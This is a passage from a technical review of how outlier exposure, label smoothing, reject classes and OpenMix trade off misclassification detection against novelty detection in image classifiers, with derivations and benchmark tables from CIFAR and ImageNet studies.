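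This reversal requires a lot of overlap between outliers and known images. With the usual weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, $a = 0.5$ means that outliers are twice as dense as known images at that point, though the order flips once they are 1.2 times as dense. Less overlap is needed when the two images have closer true top probabilities. For example, images with true top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 swap if outliers are more than an eighth as dense as known images around the first and absent around the second.

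The same effect occurs with the cats and dogs on the line. With the evenly spread novel inputs as outliers and $\lambda = 0.5$, the score of an animal at 4 drops from almost 1 to 0.73. The score of an animal at 0.5, where the classifier is wrong 12% of the time, drops only from 0.88 to 0.77, so this animal now ranks above the one at 4.

OE's output probabilities alone are not enough to undo this mixing. Suppose that, for the first of the ten-class images, the remaining probability of 0.1 is split evenly among the other nine classes. OE then outputs 0.50 for the top class and about 0.056 for each of the others. It gives the same output for an image that looks nothing like an outlier but has a true top probability of 0.50, with the rest also split evenly. The two predictions therefore get the same confidence score, even though the first is wrong 10% of the time and the second 50%.

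### Why the harm needs overlap or imperfect learning

By the same formula, this explanation applies only if $a(x)$ varies between known images. If outliers never occur where known images do, $p_{\text{out}}(x) = 0$ for every known image, so $a(x) = 1$ and MSP equals the true top probability. The ideal solution then detects novelty without harming the ranking of errors. If outliers and known images overlap but $a(x)$ is the same for every known image, the formula multiplies every excess over $1/K$ by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

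In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, the bell-shaped classes in the illustration extend into the region of the novel inputs, but Zhu and colleagues' definition of novelty detection assumes that known and novel inputs occupy separate parts of the input space. This is a difficulty for their argument because, under that assumption, the density ratio would never require rejecting a known image, and the two rules could be used together without conflict.

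The amount of real overlap is uncertain. The 300,000 random images exclude the CIFAR classes, but at CIFAR's resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, a blurred cat may look the same as a blurred animal from outside those classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish CIFAR images from outliers, which they took from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 test images, the network accepted only 0.02% of unseen OpenImages pictures. For nearly all of the accepted CIFAR-100 images, $a(x)$ must therefore be very close to 1. The other 5% could still overlap with the outliers, and moving just 2% of correct predictions to the bottom of the ranking could lower error AUROC by up to two points. The overlap may also be larger in the experiments that measured the harm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because their outliers came from the same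 web collection as the CIFAR images.

Adding the same constant to every class's score and multiplying by a positive factor never changes which class scores highest, so the ideal OE solution makes the same predictions as an ordinary classifier and has the same accuracy. The ResNet50 of Cen and colleagues fits this pattern, since it kept its accuracy and lost only ranking quality. But the ResNet110 of Zhu and colleagues lost two points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. Overlap cannot explain that loss at the ideal solution, so in that case, at least, something went wrong in learning.

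Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their result holds only in the limit and that a network may approach the limit extremely slowly. A real network has to infer from a finite sample where the known images end and the outliers begin. If it makes that transition too gradual, it can lose confidence in an unusual but easily recognised cat, even though no outlier looks like it. The network then behaves as if $a(x)$ were below 1, and the ranking worsens as the formula describes. Compressed internal features, which Zhu and colleagues blame in *OpenMix*, would be another form of imperfect learning.

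One could test this directly by estimating $a(x)$ for each known test image and checking whether the correct predictions that lost rank have low values. Even if they do, this would not explain the harm from LogitNorm, because the derivation does not apply to methods that train without outliers.

### Keeping the two quantities apart

OE mixes the two quantities because it has to express both through the same $K$ probabilities. A reject class removes this constraint by giving the network an extra output, with every outlier labelled as class $K+1$. The derivation is the same as before, except that the outliers' weight $\lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$ now goes entirely to the new class. The ideal output becomes

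$$q_y = a(x)\,p(y \mid x) \quad \text{for } y \le K, \qquad q_{K+1} = 1 - a(x)$$

Dividing each known class's probability by the total for all known classes cancels $a(x)$:

$$\frac{q_y}{1 - q_{K+1}} = \frac{a(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{a(x)} = p(y \mid x)$$

Renormalising works for any input with $a(x) > 0$, however much the outliers overlap the known data. The image with a true top probability of 0.9 and $a = 0.5$ receives 0.45 for its top class and 0.50 for the reject class. Renormalising gives $0.45/(1 - 0.50) = 0.9$, so the image again ranks above the one with 0.6. Without this step, its score would stay at 0.45 and it would rank lower, so a reject class prevents the reversal only if the engineer also changes the score.

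The network does not need an extra output. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Energy training, a method from 2020, uses this freedom to mark outliers. The energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, falls when all the logits rise together, and training lowers it for known images and raises it for outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that at the ideal solution the softmax probabilities equal the true class probabilities and the energy encodes $a(x)$, so one network can represent both quantities without conflict.

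In their experiments, however, energy training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.16% to 73.47%, although the ideal solution would have preserved it. Accuracy did not fall with OE (77.19%) or a reject class (77.61%) in the same comparison. They do not report how well any of these networks ranked its errors.

The comparison shows how much the usefulness of a pure novelty score depends on the kind of novelty. The table gives FPR95 in percent for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as far novelty and CIFAR-10 images as near novelty.

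| Training and score | House numbers | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 75.50 | 80.55 |
| OE, MSP | 47.36 | 84.64 |
| Reject class, probability of being known | 11.58 | 93.94 |
| Reject class, top known-class probability without renormalising | 37.06 | 84.50 |

The probability of being known, which estimates $a(x)$, was by far the best score for house numbers and the worst for CIFAR-10 images. The density ratio is optimal only for novelty that resembles the training outliers, and the CIFAR-10 images apparently looked more like CIFAR-100 than like OpenImages. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novelty, the same score (72.00%) again did worse than ordinary MSP (60.43%), and the top known-class probability (55.16%) did better than both. Uncertainty about the class seems to be useful evidence of near novelty, as it is for inputs between the two classes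 on the line. The case for an unavoidable conflict is therefore strongest for far novelty, where a classifier can strongly favor one class even though the input belongs to none of the known classes.

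## Second explanation: the training erases how hard each example is

The conflict between the two ideal rules doesn't explain the lost accuracy or the harm from LogitNorm. In *OpenMix*, Zhu and colleagues look for the cause in how the network learns. An ordinary classifier tends to be more confident about a sharp photograph of a cat than a blurred one, even when it labels both correctly, so its score reflects how hard each example is. They argue that OE removes much of this information, making errors harder to separate from correct predictions.

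Their first evidence comes from a WideResNet that they followed through training on CIFAR-10. OE clearly lowered its average confidence in correct predictions, and its error AUROC stayed below the ordinary network's, although the final gap was tiny. Lower confidence reduces error AUROC only if some correct predictions lose more confidence than the errors do.

### Feature space uniformity

Before it computes logits, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. Zhu and colleagues summarise how a network arranges its classes by a ratio, the feature space uniformity:

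$$\text{uniformity} = \frac{\text{average distance between images of the same class}}{\text{average distance between class means}}$$

If two cats are typically 4 units apart and the class means are 10 units apart, uniformity is 0.4. A low value means the classes are compact compared with the gaps between them. OE lowered uniformity and also moved the class means further apart.

Compact classes should help novelty detection because they leave more empty space for novel images to fall into. Misclassified images are harder to separate from correctly classified ones because they come from the known classes and their features lie much closer to those of correct predictions. If a cat image's features already lie near the edge of the dog class, making that class more compact can leave the cat image among the dog images.

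Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two tasks work best in different but overlapping ranges of uniformity. Moderately decreasing an ordinary network's uniformity helps novelty detection but immediately harms error detection. A larger decrease harms both, because the network maps novel images into the compact classes as well. A moderate increase helps both, until the classes become so diffuse that correct predictions no longer stand out. If this is right, the trade-off is avoidable, since some networks would fall in the range that suits both tasks.

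The evidence for these ranges is a correlation across seven training methods, including ordinary training, OE and LogitNorm. Zhu and colleagues report that each method's position on the scale fits its results, but the methods differ in much more than uniformity. The ratio can also fall when the gaps between classes widen, even if no class becomes tighter. Compact, well-separated classes usually go with confident predictions, so low uniformity alone does not explain why OE lowers confidence in correct predictions.

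### Label smoothing as outlier exposure on known images

To explain the mechanism, Zhu and colleagues compare OE to label smoothing, a common technique for improving accuracy and reducing overconfidence. Smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of each training label and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for a cat is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for every other class.

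*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020) describes label smoothing as outlier exposure applied to the known images. If the known images also serve as the outliers in the OE loss, the loss trains each one toward its own label with weight 1 and toward the uniform distribution with weight $\lambda$. Dividing the loss by $1+\lambda$ gives label smoothing with $\alpha = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

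In the formula for OE's ideal output, smoothing makes $a(x)$ equal to $1-\alpha$ for every image, so ideal learning would leave the ranking unchanged. Any harm from smoothing must therefore come from imperfect learning, but it can be large. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* reports that smoothing left a WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 95.9% but cut its error AUROC from 93.14% to 83.59%.

### How smoothing changes the ranking

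Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the harm to the gradient, which tells training how to adjust each logit. Let $q_k$ be the network's probability for class $k$ and $p(k \mid x)$ the true probability. The gradients of the ordinary loss and the smoothed loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p(k \mid x), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{smoothed}}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - (1-\alpha)\,p(k \mid x) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

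Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing:

$$\alpha\left(p(k \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive difference pushes the logit down. The $\alpha/K$ part is the same for every logit, so it doesn't affect the softmax probabilities. For the top logit, $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the prediction is correct. Smoothing therefore suppresses the top logit more when the prediction is more likely to be correct.

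Suppose a ten-class network gives two images the same MSP, but its prediction has a 95% chance of being right for the first and a 40% chance for the second. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra downward push on the top logit is $0.1 \times (0.95 - 0.1) = 0.085$ for the first image and $0.1 \times (0.40 - 0.1) = 0.03$ for the second. The prediction that is more likely to be right therefore loses confidence faster and can end up ranked below the other.

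Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, add that when the network is wrong, smoothing pushes down the logit of the correct class, which widens the gap between it and the logit of the wrong answer. Their alternative always penalises the highest logit. On held-out ImageNet images, smoothing reduced a ResNet-50's measure of spread within classes from 0.331 to 0.254, while their alternative reduced it only to 0.300. So smoothing does compress classes, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. But the main experiments in *MaxSup* measure accuracy and features, and do not show that the compression causes the poorer ranking of errors.

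The gradient argument also has a gap, because it concerns training images, and a network trained on CIFAR eventually makes almost no errors on those. Xia and colleagues therefore checked whether the effect carries over to new images. Among ImageNet test images with similar MSPs, they found that wrong predictions had higher top logits than correct ones after smoothing, but roughly the same top logits after ordinary training.

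### Large-scale tests and a repair

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel in street scenes, varying only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the system accepted every prediction, but raised it when the system accepted only the most confident ones. When at most 1% of accepted predictions could be wrong, the ImageNet networks trained with smoothing could accept almost none.

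Adding sketches of the ImageNet classes increased the harm. None of the networks had trained on these sketches. The table counts errors among the 9,088 most confident predictions, a tenth of the total.

| Smoothing $\alpha$ | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 357 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 548 |

A simple change to the score repairs most of the damage. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2024, leaves the trained network alone and replaces MSP with

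$$\frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_{k}|z_k|^m\right)^{1/m}}$$

after subtracting the average logit from every logit. Validation data determine the exponent $m$. Despite the similar name, this is not LogitNorm, which rescales the logits during training.

The repair works because smoothing affects the size of the logits, which the normalised score takes into account. Suppose one image has top logits of 6 and 4, another has 10 and 8, and in each case the other eight logits are equal and bring the sum to zero. Both images have an MSP of 0.88, but with $m = 2$ the normalised score is 0.75 for the first and 0.70 for the second. After smoothing, the image with the larger logits is more likely to be misclassified, so it should have the lower score.

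Logit normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones, which it changed little. "Erases" is therefore too strong, because much of the information about likely errors remains in the logits after smoothing, but MSP does not use it.

### Outlier exposure leaves a different pattern

OE trains the network to make uniform predictions only on outliers. For a known image, the gradient is the ordinary $q_k - p(k \mid x)$, without the term that smoothing adds. Outliers can affect the scores of known images only through the weights that process both.

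Zhu and colleagues' results in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* allow a comparison on the same networks. The table shows changes from ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Error AUROC, smoothing | Error AUROC, OE | FPR95 for errors, smoothing | FPR95 for errors, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | −8.72 | −0.11 | +2.65 | +3.56 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −9.55 | −0.05 | +4.63 | +8.63 |
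| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | −10.35 | −1.70 | +3.13 | +7.22 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | −2.51 | −1.10 | −1.03 | +5.46 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | −1.68 | −2.14 | +0.91 | +6.32 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | −0.73 | −1.95 | +1.65 | +7.60 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing hurt error AUROC far more than OE did, while OE hurt FPR95 more. The WideResNet results show why. After smoothing, errors outscored 16.4% of correct predictions on average. An error below the FPR95 threshold can outscore at most 5% of correct predictions, so the 35% of errors above the threshold must have outscored at least 38% on average. After OE, more errors (39%) scored above the threshold, but these outscored at most 18% of correct predictions on average.

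Smoothing thus moved errors far up the ranking, as the gradient analysis predicts. Under OE, some correct predictions moved down, which fits the claim that OE lowers their confidence but not the idea that it works the same way as smoothing. On CIFAR-100, the two methods lowered error AUROC by similar amounts, but only OE clearly raised FPR95.

OE may lower confidence in any known image that shares features with the outliers, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* similarly attributes OE's loss of accuracy on unusual-looking images of known classes to training the network to be uncertain over a large set of inputs. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also describes the outlier loss as conflicting with learning the known classes.

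The two methods also have opposite effects on novelty detection. Lee and Cheon found that smoothing lowered novelty AUROC at every strength they tried, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. Compact classes are therefore not enough to improve novelty detection. Zhu and colleagues could reply that smoothing compresses the classes too far, but this is hard to test without measured limits for their ranges.

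### Evidence from neural collapse, and the missing experiments

Neural collapse is an extreme form of the same compression. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) defines it as a state in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the class means settle into a symmetric arrangement. Feature space uniformity then approaches zero.

Some of this work supports the novelty half of the argument. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) compared 80 ImageNet classifiers and found that those with tighter classes were better at recognizing textures as novel, with a correlation of 0.72. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared two sets of features from one small vision transformer. The more collapsed set had a lower average error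 in detecting novelty (83.2% against 90.9%) but a higher error when reused to classify other datasets (63.5% against 52.6%).

*NECO* (2023) cites a study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapse helps novelty detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the opposite conclusion. No published experiment seems to vary collapse and measure both error AUROC and novelty AUROC.

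*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers some indirect support for the error half of this explanation. Shin and Kim found that MSP already reflects how well a network separates its classes, so measuring that separation again adds little. A measure of how typical an image is of its class, based on feature variation outside the main directions, did help, and combining it with MSP matched or improved E-AURC in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. Variation within a class can therefore help reveal errors, and compression might remove that variation.

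Repeating Xia and colleagues' comparison on a network trained with OE would show whether the smoothing mechanism operates there. If errors had higher top logits than correct predictions with the same MSP, logit normalisation should restore some of the lost error detection. A separate experiment could hold uniformity at its ordinary level during OE. If error AUROC then recovered, compression would be a cause of the harm, not just a side effect. Neither experiment appears to have been done. The closest is an ablation in *OpenMix*, where partly uniform labels on mixtures of known images and outliers harmed error detection, but it changed the images and the labels together.

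Lee and Cheon have already trained networks that could be used for another test. They trained a "teacher" with OE, then trained "student" networks on known images only, using the teacher's output probabilities as part of each label. The students detected novelty about as well as the teacher, and sometimes better. On handwritten digits, novelty AUROC was 84.3% for the teacher and 91.0% for a student of the same design. On CIFAR-100, OE had lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6%, and the student reached 76.8%. The teacher's outputs on known images must therefore contain enough information for the student to learn novelty detection, whether OE added that information or left it there. Lee and Cheon did not measure error AUROC. If the students also ranked errors worse than ordinarily trained networks, that would show that the teacher's outputs on known images are enough to pass on the harm.

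## Redesigned outliers: mixing them with known images

If the uniform target harms the ranking of errors, a designer can change the target and keep the outliers. Zhu and colleagues do this in *OpenMix*, but they also object that the outliers differ too much from the images a classifier gets wrong. A photograph of a truck looks nothing like a blurred cat that an animal classifier calls a dog, so training the classifier to be less confident on trucks may not necessarily make it less confident on such cats. OpenMix therefore blends each outlier with a known image and assigns the outlier's share of the label to a reject class instead of spreading it over the known classes.

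### One training step

For every batch of known images, OpenMix draws an equally large batch of outliers and pairs the two. Each pair of a known image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $o$ gets a random weight $\lambda$, which sets both the picture and its label:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,o, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\, e_{K+1}$$

Here $e_k$ is a label with 1 for class $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and class $K+1$ is the reject class. The weight comes from the distribution Beta(10,10), which is bell-shaped around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11. About 95% of the weights lie between 0.29 and 0.71, so few blends are close to a clean image of either kind.

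Suppose the pair is a cat and a truck, with $\lambda = 0.6$. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 50 in the truck picture becomes $0.6 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 50 = 140$. The result is a cat with a ghostly truck over it, labelled 0.6 "cat", 0.4 "reject" and 0 for the other nine animals. The network trains on blends and ordinary known images together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda \log p_y(\tilde{x}) - (1-\lambda)\log p_{K+1}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

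Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 on CIFAR and 0.5 on ImageNet. If a network gives the cat-truck blend 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "reject", its loss is 1.26. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the outputs match the label, with 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "reject".

After training, the network chooses only among the $K$ known classes, and its confidence score is the highest of their probabilities. As Zhu and colleagues write the formula, any probability on the reject class lowers this score, so the blend would ideally get 0.6. Renormalising over the known classes would raise that to 1 and remove the uncertainty that training on the blend was meant to produce, even though renormalising protected the error ranking in the derivation for an ideal reject class. OpenMix therefore relies on the network assigning more probability to the reject class when its prediction is wrong than when it is correct.

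OpenMix mixes outliers with known images, not with misclassified ones as descriptions of the method sometimes suggest. A network trained on CIFAR ends up with almost no errors on its training images, so the blends only imitate hard cases. OpenMix adds just one output to the network and doesn't need a separate confidence network, although Shin and Kim list it among methods that train "auxiliary heads".

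### The label decides whether blending helps

Zhu and colleagues tested the two changes separately. One variant labeled unblended outliers as the reject class. Another blended the images but spread the outlier's share of the label evenly over the known classes. Together with OE and OpenMix, these variants cover every combination of image and label. The table shows error AUROC in percent.

| Dataset and network | Standard | Outliers, uniform label (OE) | Blends, uniform share | Outliers, reject class | Blends, reject class (OpenMix) |
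|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.13 | 90.02 | 87.13 | 91.15 | 92.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.14 | 93.09 | 90.71 | 93.95 | 94.81 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.14 | 91.44 | 87.76 | 93.07 | 93.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.91 | 83.81 | 82.51 | 85.53 | 85.83 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 88.50 | 86.36 | 86.24 | 88.08 | 89.06 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.20 | 84.25 | 84.09 | 86.78 | 87.45 |

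In all six rows, blending lowers error AUROC when the outlier's share of the label is spread uniformly and raises it when that share goes to the reject class. Some of the differences are small, and OE weighted its outlier loss at 0.5, while OpenMix used 1.

The cat-truck blend suggests why. If the truck's share of the label is spread evenly over the known classes, the label becomes 0.64 for "cat" and 0.04 for each of the other nine animals, so the network is trained to give some probability to "dog" and "frog" when a cat is partly hidden. If that share goes to a reject class, the other nine stay at zero. Uniform blends also raised FPR95 for errors from 43.33% to 61.83% for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. OE worsened error detection too, but by less.

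The reject class alone lowered each network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about two points and raised AURC on all three, from 89.05 to 94.31 for ResNet110. Adding blending raised accuracy above the level of ordinary training, to 75.77% on ResNet110 compared with 73.30%, and reduced AURC to 73.84. By Geifman and colleagues' approximation, about half of that reduction comes from higher accuracy and half from better ranking. On CIFAR-10, where AURC fell from 9.52 to 6.31, nearly nine tenths of the reduction comes from better ranking.

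The outliers or the reject class contribute something to these gains beyond the effect of extra blended images. RegMixup, which adds blends of two known images to ordinary training, is a good control because it reached nearly the same accuracy as OpenMix on every network. OpenMix's error AUROC was still higher in all six cases, by 0.3 to 2.7 points.

The gains are uneven, though. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the 0.43-point rise is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. FPR95 for errors fell from 30.15% to 22.08% for WideResNet on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it fell by no more than 1.6 points for any network, which is about the size of the noise.

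Blending strength seems to matter less for ranking than the label does. Zhu and colleagues repeated the ResNet110 experiment on CIFAR-10 with other Beta distributions. With Beta(0.1,0.1), about four fifths of the weights fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly pure images. Error AUROC was 92.04%, almost the same as with Beta(10,10), but accuracy was lower (92.76% against 94.98%) and AURC was higher (9.30 against 6.31). On the same network, pasting a patch of one image into the other, as CutMix does, gave a higher error AUROC (93.45%) but a lower accuracy (93.73%) than smooth blending with Beta(10,10).

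### Fading confidence for near novelty

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) blended known images with outliers two years before OpenMix, but its aim was to recognise near novelty, such as a new bird species shown to a classifier of birds. In plots of a trained network's features, ordinary outliers surrounded the region of far novelty. Many images of unknown species lay close to the known classes or inside them, where there were no training outliers, and blended images fill more of that space.

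The label for a mixed image is $\lambda e_y + (1-\lambda)U$, where $U$ is OE's uniform target. Confidence should then fall steadily from 1 for a pure known image to $1/K$ for a pure outlier. The same labelling rule lowered error AUROC in every row of the table above.

Zhang and colleagues built four tests, each with 90 to 200 known classes, from collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. For each test, they held out the collection's remaining classes as near novelty and used pictures from the other three collections as far novelty. They took ResNet-50 networks already trained on the known classes and trained them for ten more passes with outliers from WebVision, a set of web photographs, after removing 491,000 images related to the four subjects. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of novel images that the network rejects when it accepts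 95% of known ones. This share is 100% minus FPR95, so higher is better.

| Known classes | Near, OE | Near, smooth blends | Near, pasted patches | Far, OE | Far, smooth blends | Far, pasted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 | +6.1 | +8.0 | +27.6 | +20.0 | +28.0 |
| Cars | −3.6 | +6.9 | +12.8 | +12.5 | +12.2 | +12.5 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 | +5.7 | +7.4 | +4.9 | +6.4 | +5.4 |
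| Birds | −1.0 | +4.3 | +4.3 | +29.3 | +17.6 | +23.2 |

OE made near novelty slightly harder to detect in all four tests, while blending made it easier. Even with blending, most near novelty is accepted as known in every test except the one on cars. In one of the three divisions of the aircraft classes, smooth blends raised the share rejected from 29.9% to 41.4%. Blending also raised average accuracy by about one point, while OE lowered it by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends close to the known classes act as extra training data, since some classes have only tens of images. Adding mixup between known images to OE lowered accuracy by up to 10%, because similar-looking training images received conflicting labels.

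They did not measure how well their networks rank errors. The ablation in *OpenMix* suggests that the ranking would get worse, but its networks were small, trained from scratch and saw blends throughout training. Ten passes at a low learning rate might do less harm. Measuring error AUROC on the bird and aircraft classifiers would show whether the uniform share improves near-novelty detection but worsens misclassification detection.

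### How much novelty detection OpenMix keeps

OpenMix is mainly meant to detect misclassifications, but Zhu and colleagues present it as a unified method for detecting both misclassified and novel inputs. They tested it on the same six novelty datasets as OE, which contain mostly far novelty. The table shows average novelty AUROC in percent, and the last column shows OpenMix's gain over ordinary training divided by OE's gain.

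| Dataset and network | Standard | OpenMix | OE | Share of OE's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 89.85 | 93.22 | 98.04 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 92.32 | 96.92 | 98.59 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 91.55 | 94.85 | 98.20 | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 74.21 | 75.95 | 86.33 | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77.96 | 84.88 | 90.07 | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.79 | 81.23 | 88.51 | 38% |

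OpenMix improves on ordinary training at both tasks, as claimed, with a higher novelty AUROC and a higher error AUROC for every network. But it loses a large part of OE's novelty gain, and most of it for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. The gap between OpenMix and OE is wider at a strict threshold, set to accept 95% of known images. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, 51.69% of novel images pass this threshold with ordinary training, 39.72% with OpenMix and 5.28% with OE.

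So OpenMix improves the trade-off but does not remove it. It comes closest to doing well at both tasks on WideResNet, with error AUROC 1.7 points above ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and novelty AUROC 1.7 points below OE. An engineer who expects many novel images and few hard images of known classes would still choose OE. *RCL* (2024), a later paper from the same group, again describes an apparent trade-off between the two tasks.

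The six test sets contain little that resembles the CIFAR classes, so these figures may understate how much OpenMix can help detect near novelty, the kind for which blending has the strongest rationale.

### The low-density theorem

Zhu and colleagues explain OpenMix by its effect on low-density regions of feature space, where few training images lie. Ordinary training pushes the network toward full confidence on every training image and gives it little practice with doubtful ones. The blended images fall in these sparse regions, and their split labels train the network to be uncertain there. OpenMix also raised feature space uniformity, which OE had lowered.

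Zhu and colleagues support this with a theorem. In one dimension, it takes a known class with a normal density $f$, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that the density of the blends, $f_{\text{mix}}$, consists of two equal bumps of the same width, centred on −1 and 1. If half of the training images are blends, the combined density $\bar{f}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\bar{f}(x)}{f(x)} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + e^{-1/2}\cosh x\Big)$$

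This ratio is 0.80 at the centre of the class, 1.21 at 1.5 standard deviations and 3.55 at 3. The theorem's claim that the density increases everywhere beyond 1.5 standard deviations is correct under its assumption, but the ratio already passes 1 at about 1.09 standard deviations.

But interpolation doesn't produce those two bumps. Suppose the outliers also have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred on 10. Blending them with known images, using weights from Beta(10,10), gives a single bump around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The training density then rises about elevenfold at $x = 3$, falls by nearly half at 1.5, and halves at −3, on the side away from the outliers. Outliers on both sides would give two bumps, but at −5 and 5. To centre the bumps on −1 and 1 at an average weight of 0.5, the outliers would have to be centred only two standard deviations from the middle of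 the known class, where they would overlap heavily with known images.

The weaker claim still holds, because blends fill the space between known images and outliers, and 300,000 varied outliers probably lie in many directions. But the theorem also does not account for the labels, so it applies equally to blends labelled with a uniform share, which land in the same places but made errors harder to detect. More exposure of sparse regions therefore cannot by itself explain why OpenMix works.

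### Noise, corrupted images and ImageNet subsets

Much of the benefit of *OpenMix* seems to come from training on degraded known images with labels that reflect the degradation, and a smaller part from what the outliers depict. The paper opens with the idea that outliers act as counterexamples, so a network that has seen many non-adults in suits should be less certain that a suit means an adult. Meaningless outliers could not help in this way, but when Zhu and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise and algorithmically drawn blobs, even Gaussian noise notably improved error detection on CIFAR-10. Real photographs worked better still.

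The gain also depended on how close the outliers were to known images. As Zhu and colleagues gave the known image more weight in the blend, the gain first grew and then shrank. This fits the view that blends should resemble hard cases, since there is little reason to lower the network's confidence on a blend that is almost a clean image of a cat.

Training on degraded images should help most when the test images are degraded too. Zhu and colleagues tested on copies of the CIFAR test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. On corrupted CIFAR-10, error AUROC rose from 79.92% to 84.98% for ResNet110 and from 83.34% to 90.38% for WideResNet. Accuracy rose even more, from 72.27% to 82.03% for ResNet110 and from 75.57% to 88.33% for WideResNet. More accurate networks usually rank their errors better, so some of the improvement in ranking may come from the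 higher accuracy. The distinction matters little to a user, because AURC for ResNet110 fell from 154.58 to 65.51. The benefit was smaller on corrupted CIFAR-100, where ResNet110's error AUROC rose from 77.39% to 78.56%.

OpenMix also gave consistent gains with a ResNet-50 on random subsets of 100, 200 and 500 ImageNet classes. The outliers came from the same number of other ImageNet classes, so they were closer in style to the known images than most web pictures would be.

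### An outside test, and a rival without outliers

In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) retested OpenMix against ordinary training and their own radius-aware training, which needs no outliers. Their method changes the pixels of each training image very slightly, making the task harder if the network classifies the image correctly and easier if it doesn't. This should move correct predictions away from the boundary between classes and keep errors near it. The table uses MSP for all three methods.

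| Dataset and network | Error AUROC, standard | Error AUROC, OpenMix | Error AUROC, radius-aware | AURC, standard | AURC, OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 92.38 | 92.08 | 94.12 | 5.09 | 5.96 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 89.80 | 95.48 | 93.73 | 4.43 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.62 | 86.60 | 86.93 | 76.65 | 71.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 86.65 | 90.18 | 89.35 | 50.40 | 34.39 |
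| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 86.44 | 86.74 | 86.79 | 69.69 | 65.53 |

OpenMix improved the ranking in four of the five cases. The exception is ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the setting of the main ablation. There the ordinary network was about two points more accurate than Zhu and colleagues' (96.40% against 94.30%), and OpenMix lowered accuracy to 95.39%. OpenMix still did better on another measure, the share of correct predictions rejected in order to catch 95% of errors. That share was 29% with OpenMix and 38% with the ordinary network, though the 38% figure varied by nearly nine points between runs.

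OpenMix helps on the full ImageNet, but much less than on CIFAR. With 1.8 million scene photographs as outliers, it raised error AUROC by 0.3 points, and about half of the fall in AURC came from slightly higher accuracy.

Radius-aware training did about as well overall. Its networks also trained with mixup, so the pixel changes may not explain all of the improvement, but the results show that outliers aren't required to detect errors better. The reason to collect outliers for OpenMix is therefore more that it does both tasks at once. Yan and Weng did not test novelty detection.

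### Generated outliers and other successors

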